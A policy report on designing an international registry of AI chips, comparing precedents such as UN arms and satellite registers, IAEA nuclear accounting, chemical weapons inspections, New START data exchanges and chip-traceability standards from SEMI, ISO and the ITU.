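Manufacturers have to give each weapon a unique mark. The standard form shows the maker, the country and a serial number, but a state may instead use simple geometric symbols with a code. The symbol option was a concession to China and other states whose factories already marked guns that way. Governments should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years, and other records, including those on imports and exports, for at least 20.

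Suppose police in one country find a rifle at a crime scene. Its mark shows that a factory in a second country made it in 2010. The police ask that country's contact point, which looks up the serial number and finds that the factory exported the rifle to a dealer in a third country. The third country's records show who bought it from the dealer. The search can fail if somebody removed the mark, a dealer kept poor records or a government refuses to answer. The instrument allows governments to refuse to answer or restrict their answer for several reasons, including national security.

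The same method could work for smuggled chips. If Malaysian officials found a pallet of H100s, they could send the serial numbers to the United States, learn which company had bought them, and follow the sales from there. Governments would disclose records only about chips that had already turned up somewhere suspicious, so they would reveal much less than under a full registry. Chips also have a shorter working life than rifles, so a 20-year archive would be unnecessary.

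But a tracing system can't be used to count a country's chips. It also works only when someone finds a chip, and police are much less likely to recover a chip from a locked data centre than a gun that someone has fired. A tracing agreement would therefore be a sensible first step for states that want to fight smuggling together, but it wouldn't replace declarations between rivals.

New technology has also weakened the gun rules. The working group assumed that guns would be made of metal in factories, with a permanent mark on a main part. People can now 3D-print parts or assemble a gun from interchangeable modules. According to SEESAC, an organisation that works on small arms in south-eastern Europe, the UN Secretary-General said in a 2026 report that this makes marking, tracing and record-keeping more complex. States have set up an open-ended technical expert group on the problem. Chips raise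 a similar question when a manufacturer joins several pieces of silicon in one package. A chip standard would need an easier way to amend its definitions than another round of diplomacy.

### A directory of people to call

The newest of the four records, the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, lists diplomatic and technical officials whom governments can contact when they suspect a foreign cyberattack. Those governments may have only hours to find out what happened, and may not otherwise know whom to call in the other capital. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) describes how the directory came about.

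| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | An expert group's report first mentions national contact points for cyber crises |
| 2015 | Another expert group proposes a directory |
| August 2022 | The open-ended working group agrees to establish one |
| January 2023 | UN officials publish a background paper with the views of 27 states |
| August 2023 | The group's second progress report sets the operating rules |
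| January 2024 | UNODA asks governments to nominate contacts |
| May 2024 | The directory opens with contacts from 92 states |
| June 2024 | UNODA runs the first test |
| March 2025 | Governments hold the first simulation exercise |

The proposal took nine years to become a working directory of contacts. China and the United States were among the governments that hesitated at first, over issues such as the UN's capacity, the budget, sovereignty and overlap with regional directories. The working group got past this by agreeing on the directory in principle and leaving the details for later. Its chair, the Singaporean diplomat Gafoor, sent governments revised draft rules that they could negotiate line by line (Gafoor, 2023).

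Early proposals for communication tests and exercises won little support. Dominioni found that the same ideas won much more support once their sponsors presented them as ways to make the directory work. A chip group could similarly start by agreeing to list each country's responsible office, then add a common form for data centres, and later test whether the entries are correct.

The "ping" test is an email, not a timing signal to a chip. UNODA sends it to the contacts every six months and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which a UN office regularly tests entries, and it can do so because an email can show whether an address works.

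More than 120 countries had joined the directory by October 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. That is good participation for a voluntary scheme less than 18 months old, though each government had to reveal little more than its officials' contact details.

It is less clear how much governments rely on the directory in a crisis. At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, in July 2026, Argentina said the directory's success would depend on regular tests and on states being confident enough to use it. Vanuatu said that small administrations run several such channels through the same few officials, and Australia warned against overwhelming them with requests. Tonga praised the directory, but the successful cooperation it described, after an attack on its health system, relied on existing relationships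 with partners.

### What the cyber group turned down

The working group's rejected proposals are more relevant to chips than the directory itself. Dominioni notes that a few states suggested being more open about their cyber capabilities, but that the idea got no further support. Declaring AI chips would also disclose capability, and far more precisely.

Some delegations wanted a shared glossary of technical terms. Others said it would take a long time and fail, so the final report only encourages governments to share their own understanding of the terms. A chip registry couldn't work that way, because its members need a common definition of an AI chip.

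China and the United States were both wary of giving companies a formal role, for example through dedicated contact points for the private sector. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands asked for proposals on market access to be deleted. Countries that want a chip registry to come with guaranteed access to chips should expect a similar response.

The Global Mechanism inherited these disagreements along with the directory. It meets for two weeks a year, one for plenary sessions and one for thematic groups, and a conference will review its work every five years. Its first thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. Interface's *From launch to delivery* reports that China has suggested data and supply chain security as a subject, and a government could try to raise AI chips under that heading. But the United States told the March session that it would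 not support any expansion of the mandate that created new binding obligations. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so this objection is enough to rule out a compulsory registry there.

### The four compared

| | From mandate to operation | Obligation | Participation | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms register | 16 months (1991–1993) | Voluntary | 75 states in 2025 | None, but outsiders can compare both sides of a sale |
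| Satellite register | Months for the voluntary version (1961–1962), about 15 years for the treaty | Binding on parties to the convention | About 88% of objects | None, but outsiders can track satellites |
| Tracing rules | Two years (2003–2005) | Political commitment | All UN members, in principle | None |
| Cyber directory | Three years and five months (2020–2024) | Voluntary | More than 120 states | A test email every six months |

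The two registers that were set up fastest each began with a General Assembly resolution that requested information from governments but did not require it. UN officials could open each register as soon as they had a form and somewhere to keep the answers. The satellite register is the more encouraging example because governments later made it binding, once liability for accidents had given them a reason to want complete entries. The arms register is still voluntary after a third of a century.

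Legal force alone doesn't explain how complete each register is. The satellite convention has no inspectors and no penalty for late entries, and its good coverage is probably due more to radar tracking than to the law. For chips, this suggests that states would gain more from opening production records than from spending years on the legal status of the reporting form.

UN groups have been good at agreeing on common forms and the minimum facts to record, even when governments were hostile to each other. The satellite convention dates from the Cold War, and the cyber group finished its work by consensus during the war in Ukraine. UN groups have also reconciled different national practices, such as the two systems for marking guns. A UN group could probably draft much of a chip standard in the same way: a definition, an identifier, a short record and a contact point in each country.

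None of the four groups tried to make governments prove that their reports were complete. They didn't ask for compulsory declarations of total military holdings, give a UN office access to private companies' records, or protect secret entries that only certain members could read. A registry would need all of these to serve as the basis for an agreement between the United States and China. The arms register came closest by inviting states to report their holdings, but reporting them was optional.

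Drafting alone could take several years. If the General Assembly created a chip working group in December 2027 and the process moved as fast as it did for the arms register, the first reports would arrive in April 2029. If it moved at the pace of the cyber directory, the chip register would open in May 2031.

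## What do nuclear, chemical and missile declarations show about tracking between rivals?

The UN registers depend on governments to report honestly, but three other regimes have sent inspectors to check. The IAEA audits nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits chemical plants. Until recently, the United States and Russia counted each other's missiles.

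### Balancing the books on nuclear material

Most countries have promised to use uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes, such as generating electricity. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 they declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks that none has gone missing. Each plant keeps accounts for one or more areas, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the formula for closing them:

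material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything produced on the site, and shipments include losses and waste. If a store starts the year with 400 fuel assemblies, receives 60, ships 50 and ends with 410, nothing is missing. For countable items like these, the difference between the expected and actual counts should always be zero, and any other figure needs investigating.

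Liquids and powders are harder to track because operators have to measure them, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. At a plant handling 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg, which is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium, or roughly the amount someone might be able to make a bomb from. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much.

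The IAEA also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. A chip registry could likewise base its inspection schedule on how quickly chips could be misused. A thousand H100s could complete a training run banned by the draft treaty in about 12 days. That is closer to the time for plutonium metal than for low-enriched uranium, so annual inspections would be much too rare.

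Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on sealed containers that show whether anyone has tampered with them. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nobody touched the material, the previous count still holds. This would work well for chips in a warehouse, but in a working data centre, technicians have to open the servers. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that an American research facility recorded, a site with 50,000 chips would replace about four a week. Cameras at the exits would be more practical there than seals on the servers.

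### The same sum for 50,000 chips

Suppose a company starts the year with 50,000 registered chips at one site.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50,000 |
| Received | + 8,000 |
| Sold and shipped | − 3,000 |
| Destroyed after failing | − 225 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 54,775 |
| Counted at the end of the year | 54,640 |
| Unaccounted for | 135 |

The operator of a plutonium plant with 1% measurement uncertainty could dismiss a gap of 135 in 50,000, or 0.27%, as measurement error. Chips can be counted exactly, so the company has to explain all 135. Serial numbers show which ones are missing. If a buyer confirms that 90 of them arrived before the seller recorded the sale, inspectors need to look for only 45.

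A dishonest company could make the sum balance. The IAEA glossary lists ways to conceal a theft of nuclear material, and several would work for chips. The company could report 360 chips destroyed instead of 225, which is why the draft treaty requires inspectors to watch the destruction. It could borrow 135 chips from another site on the day of the count, unless inspectors checked serial numbers or visited both sites at once. It could fill the empty slots with dummies, as US prosecutors say smugglers did with Super Micro servers.

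The simplest way to hide the 135 missing chips is to list them as present. Inspectors would then need about 1,200 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

No amount of care with this formula would reveal chips that were never in the opening stock.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq declared some nuclear facilities to the IAEA, whose inspectors visited them regularly. It also ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the declared ones. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after a US-led coalition defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War.

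Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these safeguards. But Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that went undetected under the same type of agreement. The accounting seems to have worked well enough that governments cheated at sites it didn't cover.

The negotiators had left this gap partly on purpose. Experts cited by Baker say the negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that few countries could build a complete fuel supply chain alone, and that governments would not accept inspectors roaming freely. The founders of a chip registry could easily repeat the first assumption, although satellites can't identify small data centres.

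In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples at sites it already inspected. The rest needed new consent from each country, and led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol added three main things:

- Governments report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and other buildings on nuclear sites.
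- Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or less in some cases.
- Inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although the government may offer a nearby location if it can't provide access.

A chip registry could copy the wider reporting by asking about server factories, large orders of cooling equipment and buildings next to data centres. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can later find on a wall, but chips leave no such trace, so a registry couldn't copy the sampling. A thousand H100s fill about 125 servers, which a crew might remove within 24 hours. The power cables and cooling pipes left behind would be suspicious but wouldn't show inspectors how many chips had been there.

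The IAEA also has no reliable way of its own to decide where to look. According to Baker, it depends mostly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In a registry shared by the United States and China, many tips about one country would come from the other's spies, so inspectors would need their own evidence to convince anyone else.

Even with the protocol, confirming that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activity is slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still assessing this in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both agreements. Many other states had not accepted the protocol. Baker nevertheless recommends starting with a limited system, because all the strongest nuclear regimes grew out of weaker ones. That is probably the only politically realistic approach for chips too, but the registry's members should agree at the start how they will widen inspectors' access. Otherwise,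 they might widen it only after discovering a major violation, as happened with Iraq's secret nuclear program.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have legitimate uses. Phosgene, used as a poison gas in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. The convention therefore requires governments to declare relevant activity in civilian industry as well as any weapons. It sorts the chemicals into three schedules, ranging from those with little or no peaceful use (Schedule 1) to those that industry produces in large quantities (Schedule 3).

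Companies give their figures to their own government, which sends them to the OPCW. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) is a reminder that every member has to do this annually. The UK government submitted its declaration for 2024 on time, on 18 March 2025, when the figures for January 2024 were about 14 months old. A chip registry could use the same reporting chain but would have to be much faster.

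Inspectors then check a selection of plants. By the end of August 2025, they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). That is about 170 a year, compared with about 2,900 for the IAEA.

Chemical companies worried about losing trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and its inspection rules allow "managed access" at sensitive sites. The host country can cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only buildings they pick at random.

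These protections would suit data centres. An inspector's scanner could show only whether a serial number was on the list, and the operator could turn off every screen in the room. The IAEA's experience is also encouraging. Baker quotes its 1998 statement that no case of it disclosing safeguards information without authorisation had been substantiated, though companies might not know if information had leaked to a foreign intelligence service.

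The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for the United States and China than the IAEA's safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states and doesn't require them to put their own nuclear material under inspection. The chemical convention, which all but four countries have joined, applies the same rules to every member, so both countries have accepted international inspectors in private factories. It helped that they had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas both are trying to acquire more AI chips.

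### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. It said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and in January 2016 verified that none of them remained.

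The OPCW never accepted that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. Its staff interviewed people from the weapons programme, took samples and compared documents. In response, Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times. By the time rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the inspectors had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

Syria's new government let inspectors into places they had been unable to visit. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that by early June the government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

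In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The search continues, and the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in early November OPCW inspectors identified more equipment that had probably been used to produce or deliver chemical weapons.

Inspectors had been right to distrust the declaration for more than a decade, but they found the weapons only after the government changed. Chip inspectors might similarly report for years that a country's purchases and declarations didn't match without ever seeing the missing chips. Such a warning would still help a rival prepare for the worst, but it would do little to preserve an agreement.

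The convention has a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection," which any member can demand at short notice in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. As of October 2025, no member had ever requested one, even in Syria. Governments may fear exposing their intelligence sources, or helping the accused if inspectors find an empty building. Baker's design for counting chips relies on challenge inspections to investigate undeclared sites, and these work only if rivals are willing to request them.

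### Missiles with serial numbers

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, is the only one of the three regimes in which rivals of similar strength counted weapons that both intended to keep. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged databases listing the number, type and location of their missiles and bombers. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a missile left the factory, moved to another base or was destroyed. They sent more than 25,000 of these notifications in the treaty's first 12 years. The notifications kept the databases useful between exchanges, and the draft treaty's transfer notices would do the same for a quarterly chip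 register.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the count didn't match what the hosts had said, the whole declaration became suspect.

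Eighteen visits a year were enough because each country had only a few dozen bases and other declared sites. At that rate, inspectors would visit each site in a country with 100 large data centres about once every five and a half years, but they could check hundreds of chips on each visit.

Inspectors went only to declared sites. Both governments used satellites to look for hidden missiles, and the treaty prohibited interfering with the satellites or deliberately concealing weapons from them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that a similar commitment could improve satellite monitoring of data centres. They note that a government might otherwise put a data centre underground, hide it inside a power station or pump its heat into a large body of water. A ban on disguising data centres would let a rival object to the disguise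 without first proving that there were chips inside.

Serial numbers and inspections didn't prevent disputes over what counted under New START. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, recounts Russia's complaint that the United States wrongly excluded 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States said it had converted them so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. A chip registry would have the same problem with chips that owners had disabled or slowed down, so its standard should define exactly when a chip stops counting and how an inspector can confirm it.

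Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties that had extensive inspections, and it concerned the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. This is a good record, but neither side is known to have tried to exceed its limits by a large margin, so nobody knows how well the system would have detected such an attempt.

New START ended for political reasons before any such test took place. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia also stopped the data exchanges, although both governments said they were still observing the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*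 (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. Russia argued that Britain and France should also be covered. The day after the old treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides had agreed that new talks should begin quickly. In late September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was still complaining that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

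A similar break in updates would do more damage to a chip registry. Missiles stay in service for decades and their silos remain visible in satellite images, so a three-year-old database still describes an arsenal fairly well. A chip registry that went three years without updates would probably leave out most of a country's computing power.

China's refusal also suggests that it might resist a chip registry. Its arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, but the United States and Russia each have about 4,000. Experts cited by Fox News think Beijing is unlikely to accept limits while it is still catching up. China is also behind in AI chips. A registry needn't set limits, but Beijing might suspect that limits would follow.

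### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

AI chips have something in common with the goods in each regime, but no regime has dealt with the whole combination.

| | Nuclear material | Listed chemicals | Missiles and bombers | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors check the amount | Weigh, measure or count | Check production records and plants | Count | Count |
| Who has them | Governments and energy companies | Mostly private companies | Armed forces | Mostly private companies |
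| Scale | 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb | Large commercial trade | Up to 800 launchers and bombers a side | About 20 million worldwide |
| Can someone abroad use them remotely? | No | No | No | Yes, by the hour |
| How long they stay useful | Decades or longer | Until a factory uses them up | Decades | A few years |

The main argument against the nuclear comparison is that a rival learns much more from a count of plutonium than from a count of chips. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system falls as algorithms improve, and the same chips can be used for harmless work such as weather forecasting. A country must also have the plutonium itself to make a bomb, whereas it can rent computing power abroad, so its chip declaration may be accurate and still miss much of what its companies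 use.

The politics also differ, because governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had made the danger obvious. Baker acknowledges that some of the risks from AI are more speculative and that governments are probably less willing to pay for intrusive checks. On this view, comparing a chip registry to the IAEA makes it look easier to agree on and more useful than it would be.

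Supporters of the comparison can reply that a registry only has to count chips, which are easier to count than plutonium because they don't come as liquids or powders and each can carry its own identifier. Advanced chip production is also much more concentrated than uranium mining and processing, so an undeclared supply could come from fewer places. Nuclear monitoring already has to deal with civilian uses too, since the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

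Judging by the chemical convention, private ownership and trade look manageable. Nuclear safeguards also offer a precedent for easing companies' fears of losing out to competitors. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their energy industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, which reportedly helped to persuade the others. The United States could make a similar offer by registering commercial data centres at home on the same terms as those abroad.

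Inspectors can check a random sample, so the large number of chips is less of a problem than it seems. Chips' short working lives can even help, because hidden chips lose value over time, unlike hidden plutonium.

The reply is convincing about counting but doesn't answer the objection about rented chips. None of the three regimes has a procedure for a customer in another country who uses a declared item for an hour. A chip registry would therefore have to record who rents the chips as well as the chips themselves.

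Better accounting can't supply the political will either. Baker expects governments to accept more demanding checks if the risks from AI become more pressing, as they did with nuclear inspections after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered. But Iraq had lost a war by then, and the countries that accepted the Additional Protocol were mostly agreeing to prove that they had no weapons. The United States and China would be showing each other how much of a valuable technology they have. New START is the best evidence that rivals can do this, and it lasted only while both sides thought the exchange was worthwhile.

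## Could technical and industry bodies set the standard instead?

Engineers could agree on a format for recording chip counts while governments argue over whether to exchange them. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes standards as documents that set out requirements or characteristics for a product or process, and it describes the organisations that write them as voluntary. Those organisations could therefore set the format but could not compel anyone to report.

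A common format would be useful even before anyone is required to use it. Without one, officials comparing Malaysia's planned data-centre declarations with American exporters' reports would first have to work out whether both sides meant the same thing by "one chip".

### Who belongs and how they vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country. The IEC covers close to 170 countries and coordinates 30,000 experts, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ISO's American member is a private non-profit, and its Chinese member is a government agency.

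ISO and the IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The two rivals therefore already work in the same committee, though it writes standards for AI systems, not for tracking hardware.

| Body | Members | How a draft passes | Taiwan |
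|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No member |
| ITU | States, with companies as associates of various kinds | A quick route for technical texts, and a slower one on which a single state can object | No member |
| SEMI | Companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment | Members vote, and a committee reviews the objections | Has its own committees |
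| JEDEC | Chip companies, especially memory makers | One company, one vote, then approval by the board | Companies take part |

If 30 countries voted on an ISO draft, eight would have to vote against it to block it, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. The ITU has a slower approval process for texts with policy or regulatory consequences, such as its revision of the international telephone numbering plan. That process is closer to the consensus rule of UN working groups, and a chip identifier that governments meant to enforce would probably have to go through it too.

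SEMI and JEDEC avoid the problem of Taiwan's status because companies join them directly. A Taiwanese SEMI committee approved a guide to factory data in June 2025 (SEMI, 2025). JEDEC sets the standards for high-bandwidth memory, so it already brings together the companies that supply this essential part of AI chips.

These bodies work at about the same pace as the UN. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months, and the UN took 16 to 41 months to open its arms register and cyber directory. But companies or national members can begin without waiting for a General Assembly resolution. The report also warns that large technology companies have disproportionate influence in committees, because small firms, campaigners and many poorer countries can't afford to attend. For a chip standard, those companies would include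 Nvidia, which would be helping to write the rules for its own declarations.

### Standards that already trace chips

SEMI has the most relevant documents. Its *Specification for Device Marking* (2011) covers physically marking a unique code on an individual chip, bare or packaged. Its *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), known as T23, covers tracing a device's identity through manufacture, testing and assembly until it goes into a finished system. T23 applies to single circuits and to units made of several chips, such as Nvidia's B200, though a registry would still need its own rule for counting multi-chip units.

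T23's original purpose was to find faults. If a server fails, its maker can give the chip's identifier to the supplier, who looks up the manufacturing data. Even for this purpose, where both companies benefit, SEMI says an unwillingness to share device information had previously been an obstacle.

Later standards add a shared history of each chip's movements. SEMI's T25 (2024) uses a blockchain to trace semiconductors, and in March 2026 a committee in Tokyo reviewed a ballot on revising it (SEMI, 2026). SEMI's *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025), or T26, defines the transactions that companies enter as goods pass from the wafer supplier through the factory, packaging, testing and final assembly to the distributor. A distributed ledger is a record that several parties hold copies of, so that no single party can rewrite it unnoticed.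 T26 lists complying with export rules and catching counterfeit and grey-market parts among the possible uses.

Companies could in principle use T26 to trace a batch of H100s from the silicon wafer to the distributor's warehouse. A registry's hardest work starts after that, when the distributor sells the servers, a data centre installs them and a customer rents them. T26's published scope covers none of these steps. Extending it would take modest technical work, but it would bring in cloud companies, which benefit less from tracing faults and have more to lose if they disclose information.

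NIST, the American standards agency, drafted a general framework for tracing manufactured goods and used microelectronics as its main example. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chipmakers, asked for any scheme to stay voluntary and to keep sensitive data out of a central store. It wanted the shared system to hold only links, so that a buyer with a serial number could follow one to the manufacturer, which would decide what to reveal. It also wanted limits on bulk queries, because somebody could otherwise look up all of one company's parts and reconstruct its sales, suppliers and customers.

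In September 2026, NIST published the final framework, Pease, Wallace and colleagues' *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*. The framework uses secure digital links that let suppliers verify products without sharing trade secrets, according to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*. This is close to what the association requested.

Links would work well for tracing a smuggled chip, because an official needs the history of only one serial number at a time. But counting a country's chips is the kind of bulk query the association wants to restrict. Companies might accept a common format on terms that make it useless for a declaration, unless their governments collect the totals separately.

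### Whose signature counts

Standards also exist for a chip to prove its identity. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a format in which a device such as a graphics processor presents signed evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration. The draft was written for the IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, but it is still an individual proposal. The format would let a customer's virtual machine decide whether to trust the chip a cloud provider has assigned to it.

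Another project, Caliptra, offers chip designers a ready-made security block to build into data-centre processors. The block signs its reports using a secret unique to each chip, according to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware. Anyone may contribute to the design or use it for free, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) shows that four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese designer could therefore use the block but would have no vote on major technical changes to it.

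Commercial services already check some of the chips a registry would cover. Intel (2026) offers remote checks of Nvidia's H100 and B200, so a company other than the manufacturer can handle the result. But the checks still depend on trusting the manufacturer. For some of its networking devices, NVIDIA (2026) uses a standard certificate format but supports only certificates that trace back to its own root certificate. A shared format would let every country read a certificate, but each would still have to decide whether to trust the company that issued it.

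The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most modern PCs, is an encouraging precedent. ISO and the IEC approved its second version as an international standard in 2015, with both the United States and China in favour. That version lets manufacturers choose among cryptographic algorithms, including Chinese ones. A registry standard could similarly let manufacturers choose among signature algorithms and leave each government to decide which manufacturers' keys it accepts, though rivals are most likely to disagree about which keys to accept.

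Strong identifiers also need rules for the end of a chip's life. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone who extracted the security data from a discarded chip could in theory transfer that chip's identity to another processor. T23 and T26 cover a chip's path to its first user, so a registry would have to write its own procedure for retiring identifiers.

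### China's codes for computing power

China is building its own system. In 2025, its industry ministry published a plan to connect the country's public computing resources, with identifiers and rules largely in place by 2026 and standardised connections nationwide by 2028. *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (Liang and Cui, 2025) quotes the aim of making computing as convenient as water and electricity.

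The ministry's text calls for codes that describe each resource by its owner, industry, location, type and specification, which is very close to what a registry entry contains. But the codes are assigned to pools of computing power that customers can hire, and they can also cover virtual machines and software interfaces. If a data centre replaced 1,000 chips with 1,000 others of the same model, its code might not change.

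A Shanghai government notice (2026) says the national platform is running and that regional and industry platforms must obtain their codes from it before computing resources can enter the market. In September 2025, the platform said it had linked identifier systems in all 31 of mainland China's provinces, regions and municipalities (gmt8press, *Farewell to "carrying hard drives"!*, 2025). Researchers at a state academy have since proposed a design with procedures for verifying and authenticating the codes, described in a Chinese policy journal (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

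Beijing also wants influence abroad. In its plan, the ministry speaks of leading the global development of this technology, and Chinese companies have taken the idea to the ITU. In January 2025 China Telecom, China Unicom and the equipment maker Inspur submitted *Proposed new work item M.cpii* (2025), on identifying computing power across connected networks. A year later the two carriers and China Mobile submitted a revised *Proposed new work item M.cpii* (2026), on managing the identifiers. A related draft, *Signalling requirements for resource matching in computing power network*, describes a unified way to identify all kinds of processors as the key to coordinating them globally. Its listed supporters are two Chinese carriers and a Chinese university.

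The ITU has no chip project, but it has already approved a standard, *Computing power network* (2025), that covers registering and identifying resources, though only within a single network. But the purpose is to find and sell spare capacity, and none of these texts is about proving how many chips a country has.

Washington is unlikely to adopt a numbering system that began this way. American regulators have barred all three carriers from providing telecommunications services in the United States, and the White House complained in its July 2025 AI plan about Chinese companies' influence on international standards. A conversion table would be more realistic. The registry could accept a Chinese pool's code as the name of a site and add the number, model and serial numbers of the chips inside, but only if China agreed to supply that information.

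### What export controls did to standards meetings

The rivalry affects technical committees too. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. Within days the Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which set standards for wireless networks and memory cards, limited Huawei's participation. Huawei also temporarily withdrew from JEDEC, but it was back in all three within weeks.

The longer-lasting effect was on American companies. Their engineers feared that explaining a technical proposal in front of Huawei's staff might count as an unlicensed export, so some kept quiet or stayed away. The Commerce Department found that restrictions meant to weaken Huawei were weakening American influence over standards. In June 2020 it exempted certain technology that companies disclose to Huawei while developing standards, and in 2022 it extended the exemption to other listed companies. A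 committee could probably discuss serial numbers and record formats under these rules. The exemption doesn't cover everything, so discussing the design of security circuits inside the most advanced chips would be riskier.

Some organisations moved abroad instead. In 2020, the foundation behind RISC-V, an open design standard for processors, moved its incorporation from the United States to Switzerland to reassure members worried about American restrictions. Its Chinese and American members still work on the same standard.

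*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers several groupings for AI safety standards, including one centred on US-China agreement and another with the broad membership of SC 42. It treats them as compatible. For chips, a few manufacturers could draft the identifier at SEMI and send it to ISO, where national members would vote. Taiwan's government could not vote on the text, even though Taiwanese companies would have helped write it.

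### Ships, phones and companies

Three existing identifiers show how a voluntary number can become nearly universal. The oldest is the ship number, which began with Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects and classifies ships and had long numbered the vessels in its records. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted those numbers as a voluntary scheme in 1987. A treaty amendment made them compulsory from 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tons and cargo ships of at least 300, though a commercial data company still issues them.

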